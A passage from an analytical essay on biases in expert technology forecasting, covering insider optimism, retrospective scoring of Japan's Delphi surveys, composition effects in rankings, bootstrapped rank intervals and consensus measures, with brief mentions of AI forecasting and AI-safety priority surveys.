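People who doubt that a technology will work seldom spend a career on it. If this self-selection explains the gap, then doctoral students in their first week on solid-state batteries, for example, should already be more optimistic than other chemists, before experience or funding has had time to affect them. The biostasis survey gives both self-selection and financial incentives as reasons to expect optimistic answers. Self-selection could also produce the pattern Tichy found. If doubters keep leaving a field, the people who stay and gain the most experience will also be the most optimistic, even if nobody has changed their mind.

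A second selection occurs when people decide whether to give a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about the field's potential. Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares published forecasts of human-level AI with a poll that Michie conducted in 1973 among experts working in or around AI. Of the 63 experts polled, 17 chose 20 years or less and 26 chose more than 50. Experts who volunteered published forecasts gave much earlier dates. Both groups were experts, so the difference may come from who chose to give a forecast, though one old poll is weak evidence.

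### Industry and academia on energy costs

Tichy's finding that business insiders are the most optimistic does not hold for energy in general. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) pooled 16 expert elicitations, studies in which researchers question specialists in detail about a quantity and how uncertain they are about it. The 169 participants estimated the costs in 2030 of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. All of them were specialists, so the results compare different kinds of insider.

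Most of the studies asked each expert for three cost figures: a middle estimate, a best case with a one-in-ten chance that the cost would be lower, and a worst case with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. Nemet and colleagues measured uncertainty by subtracting the best case from the worst and dividing the result by the middle estimate. An expert who gives a middle estimate of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a best case of 6 and a worst case of 12 has an uncertainty of (12 − 6) / 8 = 0.75.

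Private-sector experts were the most confident. The detailed figures are in an earlier version of the paper, where academics' uncertainty was about 12 per cent greater than that of private-sector experts. They gave higher best-case costs than academics and public-sector experts for nuclear power but lower ones for biofuels, so private-sector experts were not consistently more optimistic. Academics were more optimistic than industry about carbon capture, though that result came from only eight experts.

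The nuclear industry's caution fits the knowledge explanation, since people who build reactors probably know best what can go wrong. The caution could also be strategic, because an industry that wants public support has a reason to describe its costs as high.

How researchers asked the questions affected the experts' uncertainty more than where the experts worked. Experts who answered in person had about a third more uncertainty than those who answered online or by post, mainly because their best cases were more optimistic. If the expert in the example lowered the best case from 6 cents to 4, the uncertainty would rise from 0.75 to 1. A study that interviewed industrial experts in person and sent academics a form could therefore mistake an effect of the interview for a difference between the groups. Nemet and colleagues allowed for this statistically, but the studies had not assigned experts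 to interviews at random, so experts who agree to a long interview may already consider a wider range of possibilities.

### Surveys on AI

In some AI surveys, experts rate dangers that they study. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi survey in which 272 experts considered 24 risks. The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had 34 to 163 raters and no ratings from outsiders for comparison. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be particularly concerned about risks in their own areas. They also cite research on long-range forecasting in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

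If insiders are more worried than outsiders about the dangers they study, that would count against desirability bias as the general explanation for the gap. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so wishful thinking should make insiders less worried. Involvement, self-selection and strategic answering would all make them report more worry. People who take a danger seriously are more likely to study it, and they can get funding more easily if others take it seriously too.

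All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they knew the area. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but only 20th for severity, which only insiders rated. Insiders may be less worried about this risk than outsiders, but the gap could also arise because the two questions differ. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may seem more striking to them, or that the severity scale may miss some of what concerns them. Comparing insiders' and outsiders' answers to the question about concern would be fairer, because everyone could answer it for every risk.

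Wording can greatly affect such comparisons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median dates for two similar-sounding milestones, high-level machine intelligence and the automation of labour, were more than 69 years apart.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the US public both gave 2050 as the median year by which an AI system with subjective experience was as likely as not to exist, though each group expected the other to name an earlier year. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, put a similar question to 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters. The respondents' median probability for 2050 was also 50 per cent, although Caviola and Saad thought their sample probably overrepresented people who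 considered digital minds especially important. It is not obvious who the insiders are on this question, since people who know a great deal about building AI may know very little about consciousness.

### Which group is wrong

In the battery example, insiders expected the technology in 2032 and outsiders in 2038. If it arrives in 2040, the insiders are off by eight years and the outsiders by two. If it arrives in 2030, the insiders are off by two years and the outsiders by eight. If it arrives in 2035, both are off by three. The insider gap is six years in every case, so the two averages cannot both be exactly right, but the gap is no reason to treat the outsiders' answer as neutral.

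When Tichy called insiders' optimism a bias in 2002, only four of the fifteen years covered by the Austrian survey had passed, too few to know how most of the innovations would turn out. The difference between business insiders and academics is better evidence that something other than knowledge affects the answers, since a respondent's employer has no bearing on when a technology will arrive. That difference could mean that the business insiders were too optimistic or that the academics were too pessimistic.

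Knowing why people who work on a technology rate it differently from outsiders does not show which group is more accurate. A chemist who exaggerates to protect a grant can still be closer to the truth than an outsider who honestly underestimates the technology. For a forecast that names a date, only the outcome will show which group was closer.

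## Whether insiders' forecasts come true

Enough time has passed since the early national surveys for researchers to check whose forecasts were right. A full check would compare the dates insiders and outsiders gave with the date each technology arrived. Most published checks do only part of this, because they treat the panel as a single forecaster or were made before the outcomes were known.

### How reviewers score an old survey

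Japan has the longest record. Yokoo reports that NISTEP set up twelve expert panels for its ninth survey and also had them review the 4,320 statements in the first five surveys. The panels graded each statement "fully realised", "partially realised" or "not realised" as of the end of 2009. They rated about 70 per cent as fully or partially realised. Their expertise made them well placed to know whether a technology was in use, but they may have been generous to their own fields.

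Some statements are easier to judge than others. The 1971 survey included one about solar cell materials that convert more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and a reviewer can look up whether anyone has made such a material. It is harder to judge a 1992 statement that better verification would lead to the rapid development of large-scale software and the elimination of errors. A reviewer has to decide how large the software must be, how rapid its development must be, and whether a single remaining error counts. The panels graded this statement "not realised", but a more lenient reviewer could have pointed to better testing tools and called it partially realised, and no fact would settle which grade is right.

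A very specific statement can also mislead. The 1987 and 1992 surveys asked about large solar cells with the same 20 per cent efficiency but specified amorphous silicon, and the panels graded both statements "not realised". Respondents to the 1992 survey also expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004. Another technology took ISDN's place, so the statement failed, although the forecasters were right that computers in almost every country would be connected.

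The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a second review, which NISTEP commissioned later. It covered 1,596 statements from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The reviewers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports. They then sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts, mainly about statements that seemed unrealised or unclear. Finally, people with experience of technology foresight settled the remaining cases and checked the earlier verdicts. This procedure gave apparent failures an extra chance to be judged realised, while apparent successes got less scrutiny.

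The second review also found that about 70 per cent of the statements had come true at least in part, but the two figures are not directly comparable because it included 147 statements from the fifth survey only because the first review had judged them unrealised. The rate for the other 1,449 statements would be about 77 per cent if none of the 147 had come true since, and about 67 per cent if all of them had. *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023) is NISTEP's own assessment of old statements after twenty years.

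### How much "partially realised" matters

The first review counted a statement as partially realised if some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not all. The second review's definition explicitly included unclear statements that had come true to some extent. Vague wording therefore tends to raise a survey's score, because reviewers can nearly always find some evidence for a vague statement.

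The effect on the results is large. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* reports how the forecasts in each of the first five surveys were judged about twenty years later. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | At least partially | Score if "partially" counts half |
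|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% | 52.5% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% | 45.5% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% | 43.5% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% | 39% |

Of the five surveys, the first had the highest share of statements that came fully true, but the lowest share that came true at least in part. Across all five, weighted by the number of statements, about 71 per cent had come true at least in part after twenty years, but only about 18 per cent had done so fully.

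The share of fully realised statements fell from 28 to 10 per cent, but this does not necessarily mean that the experts got worse, because the statements also changed. Respondents in the first survey expected 24 per cent of the statements to come true within roughly ten years, while those in the fifth expected this of fewer than 2 per cent. Statements about widespread use also rose from 19 to 27 per cent of the total in later surveys. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that these are hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, and that they are often classed as partially realised.

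The "partially realised" grade also weakens the evidence that experts are sometimes too pessimistic. Yokoo lists 13 statements from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, and all 13 were only partially realised. Space tourism around the earth is a fair example, since paying visitors had been in orbit by 2009. But another statement said that people would help to balance the earth's heat budget by using natural energy and limiting the build-up of heat in the atmosphere. Respondents expected this in 2016, and the reviewers considered it partially realised by 2009. Stricter reviewers would probably have counted it as a failure.

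### What the 70 per cent leaves out

The Japanese reviewers did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. The 70 per cent figure therefore mainly measures how well the committees chose their statements, and hardly depends on the respondents' answers. If every respondent had answered "2100" to every statement, the figure would still have been about 70 per cent. The ideal score would be below 100 per cent, since the committees sometimes included rival technologies or deliberately ambitious goals.

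Yokoo also found that statements respondents expected to come true early were generally more likely to have come true by the time of the review, so their dates at least helped to rank the technologies by how soon they would arrive. However, a panel can rank technologies well and still give dates that are all ten years too early.

In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Brandes (2009) examined statements from three of the fifteen panels in Britain's first such programme. Respondents had expected about two thirds of these statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had done so by 2006. They therefore seem to have been too optimistic about timing, at least in these three areas. This evidence is weaker than the number of statements suggests, because one change in energy prices or government policy can delay many technologies at once.

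The British and Japanese results are compatible because the two studies used different scoring rules. A technology expected in 2000 that arrived in 2009 would count against a panel in the British check but in its favour in the Japanese review. *Evaluating the Performance of Foresight Studies* (Ahmed and ElSabry, 2024) quotes a much gloomier figure from the 1990s, that about 80 per cent of technology forecasts turn out to be wrong. Different scoring rules help to explain this figure too. If only statements fully realised after twenty years counted as correct, Japan's failure rate would be about 82 per cent, although some of those statements were not yet due.

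Ahmed and ElSabry also report that earlier research found experts too optimistic about the near future and too pessimistic about the distant future. Japan's record seems to fit. Twenty years after each of the first five surveys, between 20 and 30 per cent of the statements that respondents had expected to take longer than that had already come true at least in part. However, checking all statements on a single date can produce the same pattern. At the end of 2009, a statement due in 2003 can already be late, but one due in 2017 can only be early or still undecided. Even if respondents err equally often in both directions, the near forecasts will seem too optimistic and the distant ones too pessimistic. A fair comparison has to follow both sets of statements until well after their dates.

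Differences between fields are harder to explain this way. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected 46 life-science statements to come true after 2010, but the reviewers judged that 29 of them had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where many statements also had distant dates, only one or two had come true early. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, also concluded that the surveys' effectiveness varied by field. If insiders in life science and energy gave earlier dates than outsiders, their optimism would have made their forecasts more accurate on those 29 life-science statements and less accurate on many energy statements.

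### Errors that insiders and outsiders share

A panel's forecast can be wrong because everybody missed the same obstacle or because insiders pulled the average away from the truth. For averages, the two parts add up exactly:

panel's error = outsiders' error + (insiders' share of the panel × insider gap)

Suppose again that insiders expect solid-state batteries in 2032, outsiders expect them in 2038, and a quarter of the panel are insiders. The panel's average forecast is 2036.5. If the batteries arrive in 2042, that average is 5.5 years too early. Without the insiders, it would still be four years too early, so their additional optimism accounts for 1.5 years of the error. If the batteries arrive in 2034, the outsiders' forecast is four years too late, and the insiders' optimism reduces the panel's error to 2.5 years.

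Results for a whole panel, such as the British ones, give only the left-hand side of this equation. They are good evidence that a panel was too optimistic, but they don't show whether its insiders forecast better or worse than its other members.

One Japanese example suggests how large a shared error can be. Several surveys included a statement about preventing the spread of cancer in both the medical and the life-science questionnaires, so two groups of respondents dated it separately. In 1982, one group expected effective measures by 1999 and the other by 2003. In 1987, the dates were 2002 and 2005. In 1992, the life-science group expected them by 2007 and the medical group by 2011. The reviewers judged that there were still no such measures at the end of 2009. The two groups in 1982 differed by four years, but even the later date was at least six years too early, so choosing the better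 group would have corrected less than half of the other group's error. The example doesn't measure the insider gap, because both groups presumably included many specialists, and it may not be typical, because Yokoo chose it as a case that experts had repeatedly postponed.

### Expert-only panels

Some researchers have compared respondents by expertise without waiting to see whether the forecasts came true. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) analysed Japan's fifth survey, whose respondents included specialists and people who knew less about the field. They concluded that the survey would be more reliable with panels of experts only.

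Their conclusion about reliability must rest mainly on the experts' answers rather than on whether the forecasts came true, because there were almost no outcomes to check by 1997. The survey dated from 1992, and respondents had expected fewer than 2 per cent of its statements to come true in the short term. Yoon and Lee (1998) use "reliability" in a similar way in a Korean study, *An Analysis of the Reliability of Technology Forecasting Outcomes*. They examined a forecast of industrial technology for 2010 and found that the panellists answered consistently. Panellists with high expertise were more confident in their answers, while the answers of those with low expertise converged more. These findings do not show which group was closer to what happened by 2010.

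Tichy advised the opposite, mixing insiders with other respondents, because the insiders in the Austrian survey were the most optimistic. The two recommendations address different problems, reliability and accuracy. If a survey used only battery chemists, another group of battery chemists might well give almost the same date, since they read the same journals and attend the same conferences. The result would be reliable, but if the chemists all underestimate how long it takes to build factories, the date will be too early every time. Adding outsiders could make the result less stable but more accurate, or less accurate if the chemists were right.

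Neither side had the outcomes needed to settle this. NISTEP had part of the material by 2005, when it published its appendix on expertise bias alongside one on how far the forecasts in the first four surveys had come true. A direct test would take clearly worded statements that came true in a known year, split the original answers by self-rating and calculate each group's error. It would also have to include statements that are still unrealised, because leaving them out would remove the worst cases of optimism and make the group that forecast earlier dates look more accurate than it was.

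### Experts' and novices' ranges

Laboratory experiments can compare insiders and outsiders directly, because the experimenters know the answers. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, 40 questions. Half were about the IT industry and half about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value.

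Each participant was an insider on one set of questions and an outsider on the other. This design is better than comparing chemists with civil servants, who may also differ in age, education and boldness. If the professionals had been generally more cautious than the students, they would have been more cautious on both sets.

A well-calibrated participant's 90 per cent ranges would contain the true value for about 36 of the 40 questions. In earlier research, people's 90 per cent ranges typically contained it only about half the time. McKenzie and colleagues found that insiders were about as overconfident as outsiders. The midpoints of insiders' ranges were closer to the true values, which should have produced more hits, but their ranges were also narrower, which offset that advantage.

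The same thing could happen with a technology forecast. Suppose a battery arrives in 2036, after an insider gave a range of 2031 to 2035 and an outsider gave 2035 to 2049. The midpoint of the insider's range is three years off and the outsider's is six years off, but only the outsider's range contains the right year. The insider gives the better single date, but the insider's narrow range would mislead someone who has to plan for the latest likely date. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices, so users of a survey will probably make the same mistake.

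These results support the view that insiders know more, but they do not test insiders' optimism, because the questions were about facts that had no bearing on participants' careers, such as the percentage of students from San Diego. Overconfidence also differs from optimism in that an overconfident chemist gives too narrow a range of dates, which may be too early or too late, while an optimistic chemist gives a range that is too early, however wide it is.

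Experiments with real forecasts have had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Önkal and others in which experts predicted exchange rates, and whether they would rise or fall, more accurately than novices. Yet the ranges that each group gave with 90 per cent confidence contained the actual rate only 40 to 56 per cent of the time. In a study by Yates and others, graduate students of finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates. More recently, the economists whom Werner and Zeidler tested were far better than ordinary households at predicting the results of an education experiment. All three studies scored both groups on the same outcomes, which makes it possible to distinguish errors that both groups make from errors that only experts make. But the exchange-rate forecasts looked only a day or a week ahead, and the economists predicted the results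 of a single study. Technology forecasts over twenty years leave much more time for events outside the experts' field to affect the outcome.

### Newer reviews and forecasts of AI

Scored forecasts are rare compared with the number of surveys. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (2022) alone covers 42 large ones, while Ahmed and ElSabry note that few publications assess foresight projects compared with the number that present them. In 2022, they checked the forecasts from Egypt's first energy foresight exercise, which dated from 2017 and had target years of 2022 and 2027. The forecasts for solar energy were more accurate than those for the other two areas, energy efficiency and fossil fuels. They recommend that organisers plan how to evaluate a forecast before they make it. This would help with the problems in the Japanese reviews, since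 organisers could decide in advance what counts as realised and keep the answers broken down by self-rated expertise.

Some forecasts in Michie's 1973 poll on AI can now be checked. The experts who expected human-level AI within twenty years were wrong, because it had not arrived by 1993. Those who chose more than fifty years may have been too pessimistic, depending on what counts as human-level. The poll included nobody from outside the field, so it cannot show whether outsiders would have done better.

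Japan's surveys illustrate an error that neither insiders nor outsiders could have corrected, which is leaving a technology off the list of statements. Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the surveys for statements that mention AI and found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010, 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest survey. A keyword search misses statements that describe the same technology in other words, but the gap just before AI's rapid rise is still striking. Respondents can only date the statements that the committees give them, and reviewers can only score those same statements, so the 2010 survey's realisation rate will not be lowered by its omission of AI.

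## How the mix of respondents changes a ranking

An insider gap does not affect a ranking if every technology has the same share of insiders among its respondents. Suppose insiders, whether from knowledge, involvement or self-interest, rate every technology one point higher than outsiders do and always make up a quarter of the respondents. This adds a quarter of a point to every average, so the order stays the same. If the shares differ, a technology with a larger share of insiders gains more and can overtake one that both groups rate higher. This is a composition effect, a change in the ranking caused by the mix of respondents rather than by either group's opinions.

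### How A can beat B when both groups prefer B

The average rating of a technology combines the averages of the groups that rated it:

average for technology j = sum over groups g of (share of group g among those who rated j) × (average rating that group g gave j)

In an invented example, forty people rate technology A from 1 to 5, and forty rate technology B.

| | Insiders | Outsiders | Average | Average if a quarter were insiders |
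|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, averaging 4.2 | 20, averaging 3.2 | 3.70 | 3.45 |
| B | 5, averaging 4.4 | 35, averaging 3.4 | 3.53 | 3.65 |

Half of A's respondents are insiders, so its average rating is 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 3.70. Only an eighth of B's respondents are insiders, so its average is 0.125 × 4.4 + 0.875 × 3.4, or about 3.53. A ranks first, although insiders and outsiders both rate B 0.2 higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If a quarter of the respondents for each technology were insiders, B would lead by 3.65 to 3.45.

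Because the insider gap is one point for both technologies, A's 37.5-percentage-point higher share of insiders gives it an advantage of 0.375 points. Subtracting B's lead of 0.2 within each group leaves A ahead by 0.175. If the gap were half a point, A's advantage would shrink to about 0.19 and B would stay narrowly ahead. Recruiting more people does not remove the effect if the shares of insiders stay the same, since 4,000 respondents per technology would give the same averages as 40. Ranking by the share of respondents who agree does not remove it either, because the same formula applies to that share.

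B is clearly ahead in the example because both groups prefer it. If insiders gave A 4.6 instead of 4.2, they would prefer A while outsiders still preferred B. If both technologies had the same share of insiders among their respondents, A would then lead only if that share were above one half. Equalising the mix would still make the comparison fairer, but the organisers would have to decide whose opinion the ranking should reflect.

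### How the mix comes to differ

Organisers often create different mixes of respondents when they recruit. NISTEP's eighth survey had a separate panel for each of 13 fields, and subcommittee members nominated the candidates for their own field. *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005) acknowledges that comparing the fields therefore means comparing results from different populations. Company employees made up 56 per cent of the second-round respondents in electronics but 1 per cent in health, where 85 per cent worked at universities. If people in business are more optimistic than academics, as Tichy found among Austrian insiders, this difference in respondents may have given electronics an advantage over health.

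NISTEP knew from earlier surveys that experts tend to rate their own field highly, so it added a second questionnaire in which respondents rated areas outside their own field that they knew something about. NISTEP could then compare the ratings of each field's experts with everyone else's. But this questionnaire covered only 130 broad areas, and respondents rated only their benefits and the standard of Japanese research. Outsiders did not rate the importance of the 858 individual statements, so the importance ranking still compared the opinions of one field's experts with those of another's.

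Respondents can also change the mix by skipping statements. NISTEP offered a "don't know" option on the importance question in 2019, and in the eighth survey it left blank answers out of the importance scores. Excluding blanks is reasonable because a blank is not a low rating, but the average then describes only the people who felt able to judge. Outsiders are probably more likely to skip an obscure technology than a famous one, so insiders would make up a larger share of those rating the obscure one.

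Suppose 10 insiders and 30 outsiders receive the question about B, and 20 of the outsiders know nothing about it. If those 20 skip the question, the remaining 10 insiders and 10 outsiders give B an average of 3.90. If the form has no "don't know" option and all 20 choose the neutral grade of 3, the average is 3.45. If they had learned enough to rate B and agreed with the other outsiders, the average would be 3.65. A scores 3.45 when a quarter of its respondents are insiders, so B could be well ahead of A or level with it, depending on how the form handles respondents who don't know.

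Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, analysed a survey in which 91 experts judged 205 ideas for research on newborn health against five criteria. The survey used the method of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which ranks research ideas by the scores that many experts give them. The experts entered 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if they knew enough to judge but were undecided, and left the answer blank if they did not know enough. Allowing blanks stops uninformed people from pulling an idea's score towards the middle of the scale, but their absence can still change the mix of people who score it.

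### Generous and strict raters

Some respondents give a 5 to any technology they like, while others reserve it for very few. If everyone rates every technology, these habits raise or lower all the averages equally. If respondents choose which technologies to rate, a technology can rank higher because generous raters happened to choose it.

Such differences can be large. In the newborn-health survey, experts based in low- and middle-income countries gave the median idea 72 points out of 100, while those in high-income countries gave it 57. The difference was only 7 points on whether researchers could answer the question ethically, but 24 on whether the results would reach the most vulnerable groups. A general habit of scoring generously should produce a more even difference, so some of it is probably real disagreement about the ideas, although scores on the ethics criterion were already high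 and had less room to rise.

In that survey, all the experts received the same list, which limited the effect on the ranking. If they had chosen which ideas to rate, a typical idea with half its raters from poorer countries would have scored about 64.5, and one with three quarters about 68. The middle half of the 205 ideas scored between 54 and 71, so a few points could move an idea past many others.

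Groups can also give similar scores overall but rank the ideas differently. The median score was 62 among researchers and 64 among other experts, such as health practitioners and programme managers, but their top 20 lists had only 10 ideas in common. The lists from richer and poorer countries shared 8. The idea that experts in poorer countries ranked fourth was missing from both the richer countries' top 20 and the overall one. The overall top 20 included 17 of the richer countries' choices but only 11 of the poorer countries'. Of the 91 experts, 53 were in richer countries, and the overall list would presumably have looked different if the proportions had been reversed.

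Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, because two random groups from the same panel would not choose identical lists either. One could test how much by repeatedly splitting the 91 experts at random into groups of 53 and 38 and counting the ideas that appear on both groups' lists. If the lists usually shared about 8 ideas, the country difference would explain little of the mismatch.

### How much of a ranking is chance

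Even if every technology had the same mix of respondents, another panel would give slightly different averages. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of 40 ratings then has a standard error of 1/√40, or about 0.16, which is roughly how much it would typically vary from panel to panel. The difference between two independent averages has a larger standard error of √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 0.22. A's lead of 0.175 in the original example and B's lead of 0.20 after equalising the mix are both smaller than this, so either could easily be due to chance. It would take about 200 ratings of each technology to make B's lead twice its standard error, a common rough standard for taking a difference seriously.

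If the same 40 people rate both technologies, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (1 − r)/40), where r is the correlation between their ratings of A and B. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.16, and if r is 0.8, it falls to 0.10. Ratings are often positively correlated because generous people rate both technologies high and strict people rate both low, and these habits cancel out when each person's two ratings are compared. But if A and B are rival technologies, people who like one may dislike the other, and a negative correlation makes the standard error larger than it would be with two separate panels.

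In surveys where people choose which statements to rate, usually only some respondents rate both technologies. If just 10 of the 40 people who rated A also rated B, a correlation of 0.5 between their two ratings would reduce the standard error of the difference in means only from 0.22 to 0.21.

The top items in a ranking are often too close to order reliably. In the results Koiwai reports from Japan's twelfth survey, the second- and third-ranked statements had importance indices of about 1.9, only 0.02 apart. Even if every respondent chose one of the top two grades, and these counted 2 and 1, individual ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.3. With 200 independent ratings of each statement, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, more than the difference itself. The difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 2,100 ratings of each statement.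 The top five risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey are similarly close, with average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

### Intervals for ranks

A technology's rank depends on the scores of all the other items as well as its own, so an interval around its average does not directly show how uncertain its rank is. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, for example, gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for scores from 42 experts. Where many technologies have nearly equal scores, a change of 0.05 can move one of them by a dozen places, while a technology far ahead of the rest can lose half a point and stay first.

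Resampling the respondents, a form of bootstrapping, gives an interval for each technology's rank. For a panel of 91, a computer draws 91 people at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. It then recalculates the average ratings and ranks the technologies again. After 1,000 repetitions, each technology has 1,000 ranks, and the middle 95 per cent of them form its interval. A technology in eighth place might have an interval from third to nineteenth. The computer has to draw each person's answers as a set, because drawing single answers would lose the connection between one person's ratings of different technologies.

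Yoshida and colleagues used this method to find out how many experts a ranking needs. They drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 15 to 90 people, and compared each sample's ranking with that of the full panel. Samples of 15 people typically matched 12 of the panel's top 20 ideas, samples of 55 matched 15, and samples of 90 matched 16. Chance alone would have produced about two matches. They considered 15 matches stable and concluded that 45 to 55 experts give a highly reproducible result.

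Rankings of all 205 ideas by samples of 45 people had a median correlation of .95 with the full panel's ranking. This very high correlation mainly shows that samples of that size can separate strong ideas from weak ones. Scores near the top-20 cut-off are close, so a quarter of the top 20 could still change. Two new panels would probably differ from each other even more than these samples differed from the full panel, because each would have its own sampling error. A funder who supported only the top 20 ideas would therefore be making some decisions largely by chance.

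Resampling also cannot correct a composition effect. If the original respondents for A included too many insiders, most of the new samples will too. The resulting interval can be narrow and still centre on the wrong rank.

### Three raters at the top of a ranking

Small numbers of respondents and self-selection both affect a recent ranking of research areas. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, starting with people who had written key papers in each area, and 53 took part. Respondents chose broad categories that matched their expertise and then rated the areas within them. They could answer "I don't know" and were encouraged to skip areas they did not know well.

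Respondents rated each area's importance by how much they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. They rated its tractability by how much they agreed that about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score. They excluded 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question.

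Research on forecasting which abilities emerge as AI models grow ranked first. Its importance score was a perfect 5.00 from three people, and its tractability score was 4.25 from four, so at least one person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance a neutral 3, the average would have fallen to 4.50 and the promise score from 21.25 to about 19.13, putting the area in joint fourth place.

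Detecting hidden abilities in AI models had the most raters, 16, and came sixth. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of an average is 0.58 with three raters but 0.25 with 16. Areas with few raters are therefore more likely to end up at the top or bottom by chance. Resampling would not reveal this problem in the top-ranked area's importance score, because its three raters all answered 5 and every resample would also average 5.00.

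The ranking also depends on which specialists replied. O'Brien and colleagues invited roughly equal numbers of experts in each category, but the replies were uneven even after they contacted 45 more in neglected categories. They hoped that asking people only about their own areas would make any favouritism more uniform. This works if all specialists overrate their own area by the same amount, but the survey has no ratings from outsiders to check this against.

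Self-selection can also raise the ranking of a whole category. All the areas concerned with interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing concern. Three of these areas were in the top 15, each with seven ratings for importance. Since respondents chose whole categories to rate, the same seven people probably rated all three. If they were unusually worried about such systems, or were generous raters, they would have raised all three scores. The three high ranks are therefore not independent evidence of concern among AI specialists in general.

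## How to measure whether answers are divided

A technology's average rating can hide how much panel members differ, even when the panel is large and well balanced. Suppose 40 people rate each of three technologies from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and every average is exactly 3. The first technology has a polarised distribution, in which answers gather at both ends of the scale with few in between: 16 people choose 1, four choose 2, nobody chooses 3, four choose 4 and 16 choose 5. The second has a flat distribution, with eight people at each grade. The third has a central distribution, in which 24 people choose 3 and most of the others choose 2 or 4.

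Ranking the three technologies by the share of panellists who agree would put the polarised one first and the central one last, even though its panel is the most united.

The table shows how several measures treat the same answers. Two are named after their inventors, one after William Tastle and Mark Wierman and the other after Cees van der Eijk.

| | Polarised | Flat | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
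| Answers at grades 1 to 5 | 16, 4, 0, 4, 16 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 6, 24, 6, 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share agreeing (4 or 5) | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Standard deviation | 1.84 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Interquartile range | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tastle and Wierman's consensus | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Van der Eijk's coefficient A | −0.66 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

### Standard deviation and interquartile range

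The standard deviation puts the three sets in the right order, but like the average it assumes fixed distances between the grades. It is also hard to compare across statements with different averages. On a scale from 1 to 5 its maximum is 2, which occurs only when half the panel answers 1 and half answers 5. If 35 people answer 5 and five answer 1, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32. That is the largest standard deviation possible with that average, yet it is below the flat set's 1.41. Statements with high averages therefore tend to look less divided than statements with averages near 3.

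The interquartile range is the distance between the first and third quartiles, so it doesn't reflect how extreme the answers in the top and bottom quarters of the panel are. If 31 people answer 5 and nine answer 1, the range is 0, the same as for a unanimous panel. If two more people switch from 5 to 1, it rises to 4, the largest possible value.

How divided answers appear can depend heavily on the size of the panel. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round surveys on a ten-point scale with panels of 6 to 50 experts. Across these panel sizes, the typical interquartile range changed by about 3.6 points, or 40 per cent of the scale's length, while the proportion of pairs of experts who gave the same answer changed by less than 2 percentage points. The simulated experts started with random answers and then moved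 towards the nearest cluster of opinion, so real panels may behave differently. Still, a limit on the interquartile range may not be equally strict for a panel of eight and a panel of 50.

### Measures for ordered grades

Shannon entropy, a measure of spread from information theory, needs no average. But Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, point out that it ignores the order of the grades. A panel split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 4 and 5. Tastle and Wierman adapted the formula to take account of each answer's distance from the mean:

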